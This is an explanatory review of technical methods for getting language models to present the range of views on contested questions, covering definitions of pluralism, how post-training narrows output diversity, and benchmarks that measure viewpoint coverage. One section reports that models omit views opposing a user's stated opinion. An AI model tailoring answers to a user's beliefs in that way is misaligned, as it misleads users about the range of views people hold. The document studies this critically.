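# Technical methods for generating answers that span the range of views in language models

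## What is a perspective-spanning answer, and why do models often fail to give one?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Many of the questions people ask them have a right answer, but others are contested. Informed people disagree about contested questions partly because they value different things, and more facts would not end the disagreement. A model can answer such a question with one position, or it can give a perspective-spanning answer, which sets out the range of positions people hold.

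Residents of a hypothetical city might hold at least five positions on closing its centre to private cars. Some would close it completely, some would exempt disabled people and deliveries, some would charge drivers instead, some would keep access for the sake of the shops, and some would reject the plan as an intrusion on freedom.

A model might reply: "Yes. Fewer cars mean cleaner air and safer streets, and shops do well when more people walk past them." This answer would be one-sided even if every word of it were true. A more cautious model might reply: "This is a complex issue with good arguments on both sides. Supporters stress the environment and critics worry about the economy, so each city must find the right balance." This answer is inoffensive, but it doesn't tell a resident that charging drivers is an option or that some people object on grounds of freedom.

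A perspective-spanning answer would be more like this: "Some people want to close the centre completely, because streets stay dangerous as long as any cars come in. Others would exempt disabled people and delivery drivers, who often can't do without a vehicle. Some prefer a charge, which reduces traffic but still lets people drive when they need to. Many shopkeepers want to keep access because they expect to lose customers who come by car. And some people reject the plan because they think the city has no business telling them how to travel." Each position comes with the reason its holders would give. A position together with its main reason is a viewpoint.

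Some evidence suggests that making a model blander isn't enough to make it cover more viewpoints, although a vague answer can look like a safe way to span them. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on evaluating models, reports a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that a score for viewpoint coverage has a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A correlation of that size doesn't prove much by itself.

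### Three kinds of pluralism

*Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) proposes a roadmap for making AI systems pluralistic and defines three aims that people often confuse. Most later work uses its terms.

Overton pluralism is the aim that one response contain all the reasonable answers to a question. In political science the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues generalise it to the set of all reasonable answers *y* to a question *x*:

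W(x) = { y : y is a reasonable answer to x }

"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" counts an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if substantial parts of the population would agree with it. An answer is correct if it can be verified conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people of all backgrounds would accept it. A question that has a correct answer does not count as contested.

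An answer can pass the test on either evidence or support. "Charge drivers instead" could qualify on evidence if studies of other cities pointed that way without settling the matter. "The city has no business telling people how to travel" is a claim about values that no traffic study could count for or against, so it has to qualify on support. Support alone is a fairly permissive standard. If a fair number of residents believed the closure was a secret plan to confine them to their districts, that view might pass without any evidence. Sorensen and colleagues allow for further top-down restrictions, on grounds such as safety, and leave it to whoever builds a test to decide how much support is enough. They also warn of false balance, where an answer gives a fringe view the same standing as a widely held one. They suggest, as one remedy, stating how much support or certainty each answer has.

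Steerable pluralism means that a model should faithfully take on a perspective when told to. Given a question and an attribute *a* (a culture, a school of thought, a value), the model's response should be consistent with *a* or follow from it. Such a model could argue the shopkeeper's case or the cyclist's, whichever the user asks for.

Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model's answers occur as often as they do in a population. Models usually give somewhat different answers when one puts the same question to them repeatedly, so one can compare the shares. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, write the condition as

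P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, P_H is the share of people who give it, and *g* is the group of people in question.

A model can meet one of these aims and fail the others. Suppose a poll in the invented city finds 30 per cent for closing the centre with exemptions, 25 per cent for a charge, 20 per cent for keeping access, 15 per cent for closing it outright and 10 per cent for rejecting the plan on grounds of freedom. A model that gave each position in exactly those proportions over a thousand conversations would be perfectly distributional, but each resident who asked it once would get only one of the five positions. A model that gave everybody the perspective-spanning answer above would meet the Overton aim, but readers couldn't learn from that answer that one view has three times the support of another. The same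 model might also be unable to speak for the shopkeepers at length without caricaturing them. A fully steerable model will produce the objection from freedom only for a user who already knows to ask for it. Sorensen and colleagues add that a single model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, since the Overton and distributional aims may conflict.

It also matters whose views a model matches. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still reproduces the overall figure of 50 per cent. So a good match with a city as a whole is little evidence that the model represents drivers or disabled residents accurately. Their survey also shows that researchers have studied the three aims unevenly. Of 38 entries in their table of work that names both an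 aim and a real group of people to check against, 18 concern distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and only 4 Overton pluralism.

### How a model produces an answer

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given some text, called the prompt, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and each complete answer is one sample. Raising a setting called temperature makes the program draw unlikely tokens more often, while at a low temperature it nearly always draws the most likely ones.

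Base models make poor assistants because they may continue a question with another question or with forum chatter instead of answering it. Developers therefore train them further, usually in stages, into aligned models, which follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from comparisons or ratings of answers. Developers do this through either reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a second model learns to predict the ratings and supplies a reward, or direct preference optimization, which doesn't use this second model. Many developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

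Going back to base models is not much of a solution, because their outputs are much lower in quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, on open-ended requests. The base model's outputs were 3.15 times as diverse, but the aligned model's scored 5.95 times as high for quality.

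Aligned models can have trouble meeting the distributional aim. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts on which a model should choose evenly among several options, and found that over 94 per cent of calls returned the same option, even though the models could describe the correct distribution. In the car case, such a model might report the poll shares correctly but choose exemptions almost every time it is asked to answer as a random resident.

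To compare large numbers of answers automatically, researchers most often use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones. It is a crude measure of differences in viewpoint. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of a large number of models. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, which the paper interpreted as severe repetition. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) then found that between 20 and 32 per cent of pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same request were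 also above 0.8. The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition remains after accounting for this. Nobody collected people's answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much of the repetition is peculiar to machines. In the car question, "close the centre" and "keep it open" may well have similar embeddings simply because both are short answers about cars in a city centre.

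An entailment model is better suited to this. It classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, a task called natural language inference (NLI). For example, "The city should charge drivers ten euros to enter" implies "the city should charge drivers" and contradicts "driving into the centre should be free". Sorensen and colleagues proposed using such models to detect which reasonable or unreasonable answers a response contains.

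### How training narrows the range

Training rewards a base model for predicting text in the proportions in which people write it. If a third of the writers on a topic favour exemptions, the model does best by giving that view about a third of the probability. Alignment moves the model towards whichever answer scores best and, as Sorensen and colleagues point out, does not reward it for matching these proportions.

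Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out one way in which this squeezes out the rest. Their hypothesis is that human raters favour text that feels familiar, whatever its merits. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset in which raters had scored both correctness and overall helpfulness, and chose pairs that matched on correctness. The answers that a base model found more probable still tended to get the higher helpfulness score. In their model the reward for an answer is its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, and the data put α at about 0.6. Preference training also carries a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the base model. Among answers that are equally useful, the best policy under that reward is

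π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

where π_ref is the base model and π* the aligned one. Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and raising probabilities to a power greater than 1 favours whatever was already in front.

The invented city's poll shows how strong this effect can be. If a base model gives the five positions with probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, all five answers are equally useful, and γ is set at 5 for illustration, the probabilities after training are roughly 64, 26, 8, 2 and 0.3 per cent. The objection from freedom falls from one answer in ten to about one in four hundred, though no rater marked it down for its content.

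*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured a large loss of diversity in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers release a copy of the model after each training stage. Diversity was measured as the average distance between the embeddings of 16 answers to each prompt, across 15 tasks. The version trained to reason before answering kept 38 per cent of the base model's diversity, and the version trained to answer directly kept 34 per cent. Models that went straight from the base to reinforcement learning kept 93 per cent. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity in supervised fine-tuning, where it learned from the outputs of two other models. It lost the most on tasks that involve values or disputed beliefs, including 78 per cent on one set of prompts about contested topics.

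Embeddings may exaggerate that last figure, for the reason Schaeffer and colleagues give. On the same prompts, an entailment model still detected more contradiction than agreement among the reasoning version's answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different stances or was incoherent. The direct version did worse on this check because its answers had converged in stance as well as in wording.

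Alignment may not be the only cause. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) also found strong repetition right after supervised fine-tuning, and was able to induce it in base models with no alignment. A Llama 3.1 base model asked to complete a metaphor about time gave varied answers, but when the words "Sure! Happy to help" were put in front, 87 per cent of its completions compared time to a river. On this account, the favourite answer is already in the base model and alignment brings it out. The evidence concerns metaphors, and opinions could behave differently.

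The narrowing is not universal. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that, depending on the model and the dataset, answers can be more varied than the data they should match. Still, narrowing seems to be the general trend. Sorensen and colleagues found in 2024 that almost all of the base models they tested were closer to human survey answers than their aligned counterparts were. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) finds that newer base models are also closer to human behaviour than their post-trained counterparts, and that the gap grows with each generation of the Qwen family.

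### Does one aligned answer make up for the loss?

All of this concerns variety across many samples, but a user reads only one answer. An aligned model could give the same answer every time and still include all five positions in that answer. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) argues that something like this happens.

Lake and colleagues compared three versions of the smallest Llama 2, which has 7 billion parameters: the base model, the aligned chat model, and the base model prompted with a few worked examples of good answers. They used 434 short yes-or-no questions on disputed topics from ConflictingQA and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA-OE, which draws on sources such as online forums. GPT-4 served as the judge model, meaning the language model that scores other models' answers. They measured the similarity between two sampled answers by dividing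 the number of word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The averages on ConflictingQA were as follows.

| Version of Llama 2 | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Similarity between samples | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Base with worked examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |

The chat model repeats itself more than the base model. Lake and colleagues tested whether its answers had lost anything useful. For each chat answer, they drew five answers from the base model and had GPT-4 rate from 1 to 5 how much of each base answer's content the chat answer already contained. GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was. Base answers that contained something new tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones were mostly redundant. In one example, a single chat answer combines the useful points scattered across five base answers and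 leaves out irrelevant material, such as a fragment of computer code.

They then sorted the answers to ConflictingQA by stance into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, while most of the chat model's answers were "both". The paper's title reflects this result, which suggests that alignment trades distributional pluralism for Overton pluralism.

The finding is real but supports only limited conclusions. Chat answers to these questions are eleven times as long as base answers, so we should expect them to contain more. The label "both" fits the vague answer about cars as well as the perspective-spanning one, and a scheme built around yes and no has no category for "charge drivers instead". More seriously, the chat model is measured against the base model, so it isn't penalized for leaving out the objection from freedom if no base answer mentions it. Lake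 and colleagues acknowledge this and call views missing from base models a crucial source of underrepresentation.

The models are also old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the study tested no open model above 7 billion parameters. Karouzos and colleagues offer a partial check on newer models. For tasks with checkable answers, they separated the diversity lost because the model makes fewer mistakes from the diversity lost among correct answers. When they counted only correct answers, 83 per cent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38 per cent remained on short programming problems. So the drop in mistakes explains some of the narrowing, but how much varies a good deal by task. The method can't be applied to the car question, which has no correct answer. To find out whether a current model's single answer covers the range of views, one has to compare it with a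 list of the viewpoints people hold.

Five main methods can bring more of the range of views into an answer, and each draws on a different source. Prompting a model to list the views draws on what it retained from its training text. Retrieval takes views from documents that a search system selects because they disagree. In simulation, a model answers as various imagined people might, such as a shopkeeper or a wheelchair user. Combining models trained on different communities draws on what members of those communities wrote or how they answered surveys. Training with a reward for breadth, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), is meant to produce a single model that gives the range unprompted, and the reward determines which views it learns to include.

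## How can we measure whether an answer covers the views and states them faithfully?

To check an answer against the viewpoints people hold, someone has to draw up a list of those viewpoints (the reference set) and decide which of them the answer contains. The arithmetic after that is simple. Wu and Bodhwani write O_H for the reference set and O_M for the set of viewpoints in a model's answer, and define two scores:

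Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

The bars stand for the number of viewpoints in a set, and O_M ∩ O_H is the set of viewpoints in both O_M and O_H. So coverage is the share of the reference set that the answer expresses, and validity is the share of the answer's viewpoints that belong to the reference set.

Suppose the reference set for the car question is the five viewpoints from the invented city, and a model generates this answer: "Some people want to close the centre completely, because streets stay dangerous while any cars come in. Others would exempt disabled people and delivery drivers, who often need a vehicle. Some would rather charge drivers, which reduces traffic without banning anyone. And some would move the big shops to the edge of the city, so that fewer people have to come in at all." Three of the answer's four viewpoints are in the reference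 set. Its coverage is 3/5, because it leaves out the shopkeepers and the objection based on freedom. Its validity is 3/4, because moving the shops isn't in the reference set.

A model can easily do well on one score alone. If it listed twenty proposals, it could reach full coverage with a validity of only 1/4, while mentioning only the charge would give it full validity but a coverage of 1/5. Wu and Bodhwani also want scorers to remove duplicates. If the answer above added that motorists should pay for the space they take up, and a scorer counted this as a fifth viewpoint, validity would rise to 4/5 although the answer contained no new viewpoint.

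Both scores depend on how finely the list divides opinion. If the list had separate entries for exempting disabled people and exempting deliveries, the same answer would cover four viewpoints out of six, and its validity would be 4/5. Validity can also be low because the list is missing a view that people hold. For example, plenty of residents may want to move the shops, but nobody asked them.

Neither number measures fidelity, which is how closely a stated view matches what its holders believe and the reasons they give. Suppose the answer had said that some people want exemptions "because they find strict rules inconvenient". A scorer who looked only for the position would still count it, leaving the scores at 3/5 and 3/4, but a wheelchair user would not recognise that reason as their own. A stricter scorer could also require the right reason, but a yes-or-no match still can't distinguish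 a fair statement of a view from a grudging one, such as "a few shopkeepers still complain about losing customers". The people who hold a view are the obvious ones to judge how faithfully it is stated.

### Asking the people who hold each view

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,208 people in the United States, selected to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Their test, OvertonBench, has 60 questions. Fifteen are political and come from Model Slant, an earlier study of how biased people find chatbots. The other 45, on topics such as family, religion and work, come from PRISM, a collection of questions that people around the world asked chatbots. Most are contested ("Should women be mostly homemakers?"), but one asks for tactful ways to get £100 back from a friend, and it's hard to see what the Overton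 window would be for that question.

Each participant answered three of the questions. For each, they wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters. They then read the answers of eight models and rated each from 1 to 5 on "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" Finally, they voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other participants had written. The study collected 28,992 ratings, from about 60 people per question.

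A program builds the reference set from the votes. It records each vote as 1, −1 or 0 and treats two participants as close if they voted the same way on the statements they both saw. It then sorts participants into clusters with a version of k-means, a standard procedure that groups points around shared centres. Poole-Dayan and colleagues adapted this version from Polis, a system for mapping opinion in public debates. The program splits off people who fit badly and merges similar clusters, so the number of clusters varies by question. Each cluster counts as one viewpoint. In the car case, the shopkeepers would form a cluster because they agreed with one another's statements, and no researcher would have to define their position beforehand.

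This keeps language models mostly out of the reference set, but a GPT model wrote eight statements for each PRISM question so that the first participants to answer would have something to vote on.

The clusters seem to reflect real differences. On average, participants approved of 85 per cent of the statements they voted on from their own cluster and 49 per cent of those from outside it. Some gap was inevitable because the clusters were formed from the same votes. A standard measure of cluster separation, which runs from −1 to 1, averaged 0.38, so neighbouring viewpoints overlap a fair amount.

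For a model M and a question x, the score is then

Coverage(M, x) = (1 / |W(x)|) Σ 1{y ∈ M(x)}

where W(x) is the set of viewpoints, the sum runs over every viewpoint *y* in that set, and the term in the sum is 1 if the answer covers *y* and 0 if it doesn't. This is Wu and Bodhwani's coverage with the clusters as the reference set. The average over all the questions is the model's OvertonScore. OvertonBench has no counterpart to validity, so a model doesn't lose points for adding views that nobody holds.

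The definition of "covers" differs slightly from the rule that Poole-Dayan and colleagues apply. Under the definition, an answer covers a viewpoint if a majority of its holders feel that the answer represents them. Their rule instead requires the cluster's average rating to be at least 4, which means "mostly represented". Suppose five shopkeepers rate an answer 5, 5, 4, 2 and 2. Three of the five feel at least mostly represented, so the answer meets the definition, but it fails the rule because the average is 3.6. If a 4 or 5 counts as feeling represented, an answer can pass the rule without a majority only when half the cluster gives a 5 and the other half a 3, which makes the average exactly 4. If fewer than half give a 4 or 5, the average stays below 4 because the others give at most 3. Apart from such even splits, the rule is therefore stricter than the definition, and scores would probably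 be higher under the definition.

The plain score gives every viewpoint equal weight, while a weighted score counts each viewpoint in proportion to its share of participants. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a question on whether people preferred tighter gun control or broad gun rights under the Second Amendment, which produced six clusters. Suppose an answer represents only the 61 per cent or so who want stricter laws to reduce violence and the 5 per cent who see a need for regulation but also affirm Second Amendment rights. Its plain score is 0.33, because it covers two of the six viewpoints, but its weighted score is about 0.66.

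The two scores can differ by much more than that. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of eight clusters, but those four held only 7 per cent of participants. On gay conversion, the same model covered two of thirteen clusters, which held 82 per cent. On universal basic income, o4-mini covered one of six clusters, with 1.7 per cent of participants. With about 60 people per question, that cluster is a single person, who counts as much in the plain score as the largest cluster. The plain score follows the idea of Overton pluralism, but clusters this small make it fragile.

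### How the eight models scored

The table gives the scores after an adjustment for how hard each question was.

| Model | All 60 questions | Weighted, all 60 | 15 political questions | 45 PRISM questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
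| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues give the overall range as 0.35 to 0.41, where 1 would mean that every cluster felt represented on every question. The models score higher than a hypothetical answer that satisfied exactly one cluster per question, which would get 0.169. On the weighted score, however, a hypothetical answer that satisfied only the largest cluster would get 0.524, and only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, scores higher.

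Poole-Dayan and colleagues also pooled the models, counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers covered it. The pooled score was 0.687, or 0.768 with weights. The gap between 0.687 and the roughly 0.4 for single models suggests that different models leave different people unrepresented, which gives some reason to hope that combining their answers would help. But this assumes that a participant who felt represented by one answer would feel the same about a merged text in which that answer took up an eighth of the space.

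The ranking is not very reliable. On the plain score over all 60 questions, only Gemma 3-27B differs from the average by more than chance would explain. DeepSeek V3 ranks first on the PRISM questions and last on the political ones, while o4-mini ranks first on the political questions and second to last on PRISM. In an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, o4-mini ranked first. The ranking also depends on the choice of 4 as the threshold. With thresholds from 3.6 to 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but the median rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means that about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped places.

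The small number of models also weakens the finding, mentioned earlier, that answers with better coverage seem less politically neutral. The correlation was −0.41 across seven models, and with so few it would have to be stronger than about −0.75 to be statistically significant by the usual test.

An answer can include a view and still get a low rating from the people who hold it, so a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that the answers leave out 60 per cent of the views. On the gun question, o4-mini got the 0.33 and 0.66 of the example, and the other seven models scored zero. The question itself names stricter gun control and Second Amendment rights, so those seven models' answers probably mentioned both sides but got a 3 from the people on each. The rating depends on whether the view is there, how well the answer states it, and perhaps whether the answer agrees with the reader. Someone who wants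 stricter gun laws may well give a 5 to an answer that argues only for them, and a 3 to an answer that covers the range of views and gives theirs one fair sentence out of six. Holders' ratings are the closest thing we have to a measure of fidelity, but they can be higher when an answer takes the holder's side.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues do not report what instruction, if any, the models received with each question. We therefore can't tell from the scores how well a model does when a user asks for the full range of views. The eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a baseline for that generation and don't describe current systems.

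### Where else can the list of views come from?

OvertonBench takes its viewpoints from Americans who write in English. If none of the 60 people who answered a question hold a view, a model can omit it without lowering its score. Other tests of coverage have a similar limit. In Wu and Bodhwani's table, all four entries for Overton pluralism check answers against the views of a whole population, not those of a particular country or social group. Repeating a human study for each new question is also expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to list the views.

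One option is to have a model write the list and people check it. ValuePrism, the dataset from *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024), pairs moral dilemmas with the values, rights and duties that bear on them. For the car question, the list might include safety, freedom of movement and a duty to disabled residents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues object that the dataset covers only moral dilemmas and isn't grounded in data from real people. Checkers can remove a bad entry more easily than they can notice a missing one, and the model that writes the list may leave out the same things as the model being tested. A list of values also isn't quite a list of viewpoints, because someone who wants to close the centre and someone who wants to charge drivers may both be thinking of safety.

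*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) takes its lists of views from online discussions that no researcher prompted. Its dataset, WildSCOPE, has about 1,200 Reddit threads from three forums: one on economics, one on politics, and one where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Its method, PluralEval, splits the comments in each thread into single opinions, groups equivalent opinions, and summarises each group as one viewpoint. A judge model then decides which of these viewpoints a model's answer implies, which gives both coverage and validity.

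Real comments contain arguments that a model or survey designer might not think of. But these comments come from Reddit, and a peer reviewer pointed out that its users are disproportionately male. Mundada and colleagues agreed to describe their results as specific to the platform. The same reviewer noted that a viewpoint from a few comments counts about as much as a very popular one, which is the same problem that tiny clusters cause.

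Mundada and colleagues used these lists to test what happens when users reveal their own opinion. They found that the models systematically leave out views that oppose the user's, which lowers coverage. A resident who writes "I own a shop in the centre. Should the city close it to cars?" may thus get a narrower range of views than one who asks only the question. In one check on the forum about quarrels, GPT-4.1's accuracy at picking the more popular of two opinions also fell, from 77.4 to 71.2 per cent, when it was told what the user believed. These figures don't measure how much coverage fell.

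Two reservations apply to the coverage result. Mundada and colleagues ran this test only on threads with many contradictory opinions, where there was more to suppress. Another reviewer objected that they counted a viewpoint as covered if it appeared in any of several answers to the same prompt, whereas a user normally reads one. A model that gave a different one-sided answer each time could do well on this pooled count.

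*PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) uses a tidier source, Kialo, a website where users arrange arguments for and against a claim in a tree. Nie and colleagues took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the site, with 4 to 18 opinions per topic. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each opinion in five ways, borrowing details and tone from Reddit comments, which gave 3,810 passages of about 100 words each. Human raters checked 100 of these passages and gave them an average of 4.92 out of 5 for staying true to the original opinion.

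Users of the site have already separated the arguments, so they don't need clustering. But every argument has to be for or against a single claim. If the claim were "the city should close its centre to cars", "charge drivers instead" would presumably be an argument against it, alongside "the city has no business telling people how to travel", although the people who hold these views want very different things. An argument map also doesn't show how many people hold each opinion.

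### Deciding whether an answer contains a view

Once there is a list of views, a scorer still has to match it to the text of the answer. Using embeddings takes the least compute but is probably the worst method, because they capture the topic of a text better than its position. An answer can score well by using the same vocabulary as the list. Nie and colleagues used embeddings to find the closest match for each Kialo opinion among roughly 1,500 to 1,800 Reddit comments. Human raters gave these matches an average of only 3.31 out of 5 for relevance to the topic, and some got 0.

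Entailment models, which can also detect contradiction, should in principle do better. Two earlier projects, Modular Pluralism and VITAL, used them to count how many values from the *Value Kaleidoscope* data an answer contains. Poole-Dayan and colleagues planned to do something similar and first tried to reproduce earlier results. They abandoned the method because it failed on longer texts and couldn't handle sentences that make more than one claim. They considered having a language model split every sentence into single claims first, but decided it wasn't worth the effort.

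Entailment is also harder to apply to answers that span several views, because they report views without asserting them. "Many shopkeepers want to keep access" does not imply "the city should keep access", so a strict entailment model should mark the view as missing, even though the answer plainly includes it. The scorer can avoid this by rewording the entry in the list of views as "some people think the city should keep access". But then a bare mention passes as easily as a full statement with its reason, and an answer worded like the list has an advantage over one that puts the view as shopkeepers would.

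A judge model can take the whole answer into account, but it can also be too lenient. To test whether their judge matched answers to viewpoints correctly, Mundada and colleagues had two people check 100 of its decisions, half of them matches and half not. The judge agreed with the people 80 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most of its errors were accepting an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that comparisons between models remain valid because this leniency applies to every model they test, but that holds only if the models benefit equally. An answer that says there are "good arguments on both sides" touches on every topic without committing to any view, so a lenient judge would probably help it more than an answer that states each view precisely.

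Nie and colleagues tested the skills that a judge needs. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o, one of the rewritten passages together with all the opinions on its topic, and asked which opinion it expressed. GPT-4o was right 74.8 per cent of the time and the best model 85.4 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for people. Many of the errors were mix-ups between opinions on the same side. One passage argued that trophy hunting raises money for conservation and reinvests in local communities. The correct match was the opinion that hunting helps conservation, which was easy to confuse with the separate opinion that hunting benefits local communities. A judge that makes this error will credit an answer with a viewpoint it doesn't contain.

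Counting viewpoints was much harder. Nie and colleagues joined several passages together, some of which expressed the same opinion in different words, and asked models to count the distinct opinions. The best model gave the exact number 36.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 29.2 per cent. On the 47 texts that all twelve models got wrong, 71.5 per cent of their answers were too high, apparently because the models counted rewordings as new opinions. In a validity score, this error would inflate the count of viewpoints in an answer. But people were right only 44 per cent of the time, which suggests that the number of views in a text is often unclear even to careful readers. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, though they can't remove that ambiguity.

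Judges may also misread texts that concede a point to the other side before arguing their own, as fair-minded writing tends to do. In another test by Nie and colleagues, models had to say whether a text as a whole was for or against a claim. Of the 34 texts that every model got wrong, 20 had this structure. For example, some began with the health risks of legal cannabis and then argued for legalisation.

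In Modular Pluralism and VITAL, people or GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers without a list of views and chose the more pluralistic one in each pair. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this shows which answer seems better but doesn't estimate the Overton window, so both answers could leave out the objection from freedom and the comparison would not reveal it. An answer may also look more pluralistic just because it is longer. Length complicates any measure of coverage, as it did in the comparison by Lake and colleagues, so a fair test should at least report it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of wordiness and hedging on their participants' ratings to future work.

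In OvertonBench, participants rate how well an answer represents their own view, so they don't need to know the other views. The other methods require a judge to know the full range. When a reviewer asked Mundada and colleagues whether higher PluralEval scores match what people perceive as pluralism, they replied that a rater would need to know every viewpoint in the crowd to judge. The drawback of using participants' ratings is that every new model needs a new round of them.

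To reduce the need for human ratings, Poole-Dayan and colleagues built a judge that predicts them. For the 15 political questions only, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a participant's written view and that participant's ratings of seven models' answers to the same question, and asked it to predict the rating of the eighth model's answer. The predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the participant's seven other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so reading the texts improved the predictions only slightly. Copying the rating of the answer with the most similar embedding gave an error of 0.72.

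The main figure Poole-Dayan and colleagues report for this judge is a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order of models. To get it, they replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, kept the human ratings of the other seven, ranked all eight and compared the result with the fully human ranking. They repeated this for each model and averaged the correlations. This test is lenient because only seven of the 28 pairs of models involve a predicted score each time. Ranking all eight models by the predicted scores in the paper gives a correlation with the human ranking of only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranks first and people rank seventh. Without it the correlation is about 0.68, which is respectable, but a developer who relied on the judge wouldn't know which model to leave out.

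Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter before a human study, which seems about right. Three of the judge's top four models were also in the human top four, compared with an average of two if the models were picked at random. They also used the judge to score three models that no participant had rated, and got 0.348 for Grok-4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro. The judge badly misplaced Claude, so these scores are weak evidence of how well represented people would feel by the three models. If the judge's prompt is changed, as in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, its scores need to be compared with human ratings again.

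## How many views can one model list when asked?

The easiest way to get an answer that covers the range of views is to ask the model for one. A user can type the request, or a developer can put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. Prompting needs no search engine or further training, but a model can't list a view that it doesn't recall.

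Unless asked for other views, models often don't mention that people disagree. In *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?*, Fane and Surdeanu tested whether four models acknowledged the dispute over each of 1,139 disputed factual claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. None did so reliably. Reasoning mode, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, hurt more than it helped. These disputes depend on whose sources and authorities one recognises, while the car question depends mostly on values, so the result may not carry over. Still, it's a reason to doubt that extra thinking time will lead models to mention other views unprompted.

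### A general request

*Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to different phrasings of a question, includes a general request for the range of views. For the car question, the request would be: "Many people hold different views on whether the city should close its centre to private cars. Could you help map out the range of existing opinions?" The benchmark also limits answers to 150 words. The perspective-spanning answer about the invented city used about 17 words per position, so 150 words would fit eight or nine. A length limit can therefore reduce coverage even if the model recalls every view.

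Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, told seven chat models to consider diverse perspectives when answering 100 opinion questions that people had asked real chatbots. Another model split the answers into single opinions, and Yao measured the average distance between the opinions' embeddings. The instruction had a negligible effect on this distance, as did raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0. Giving the model a different one-line occupation for each answer increased the distance about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simpler methods did.

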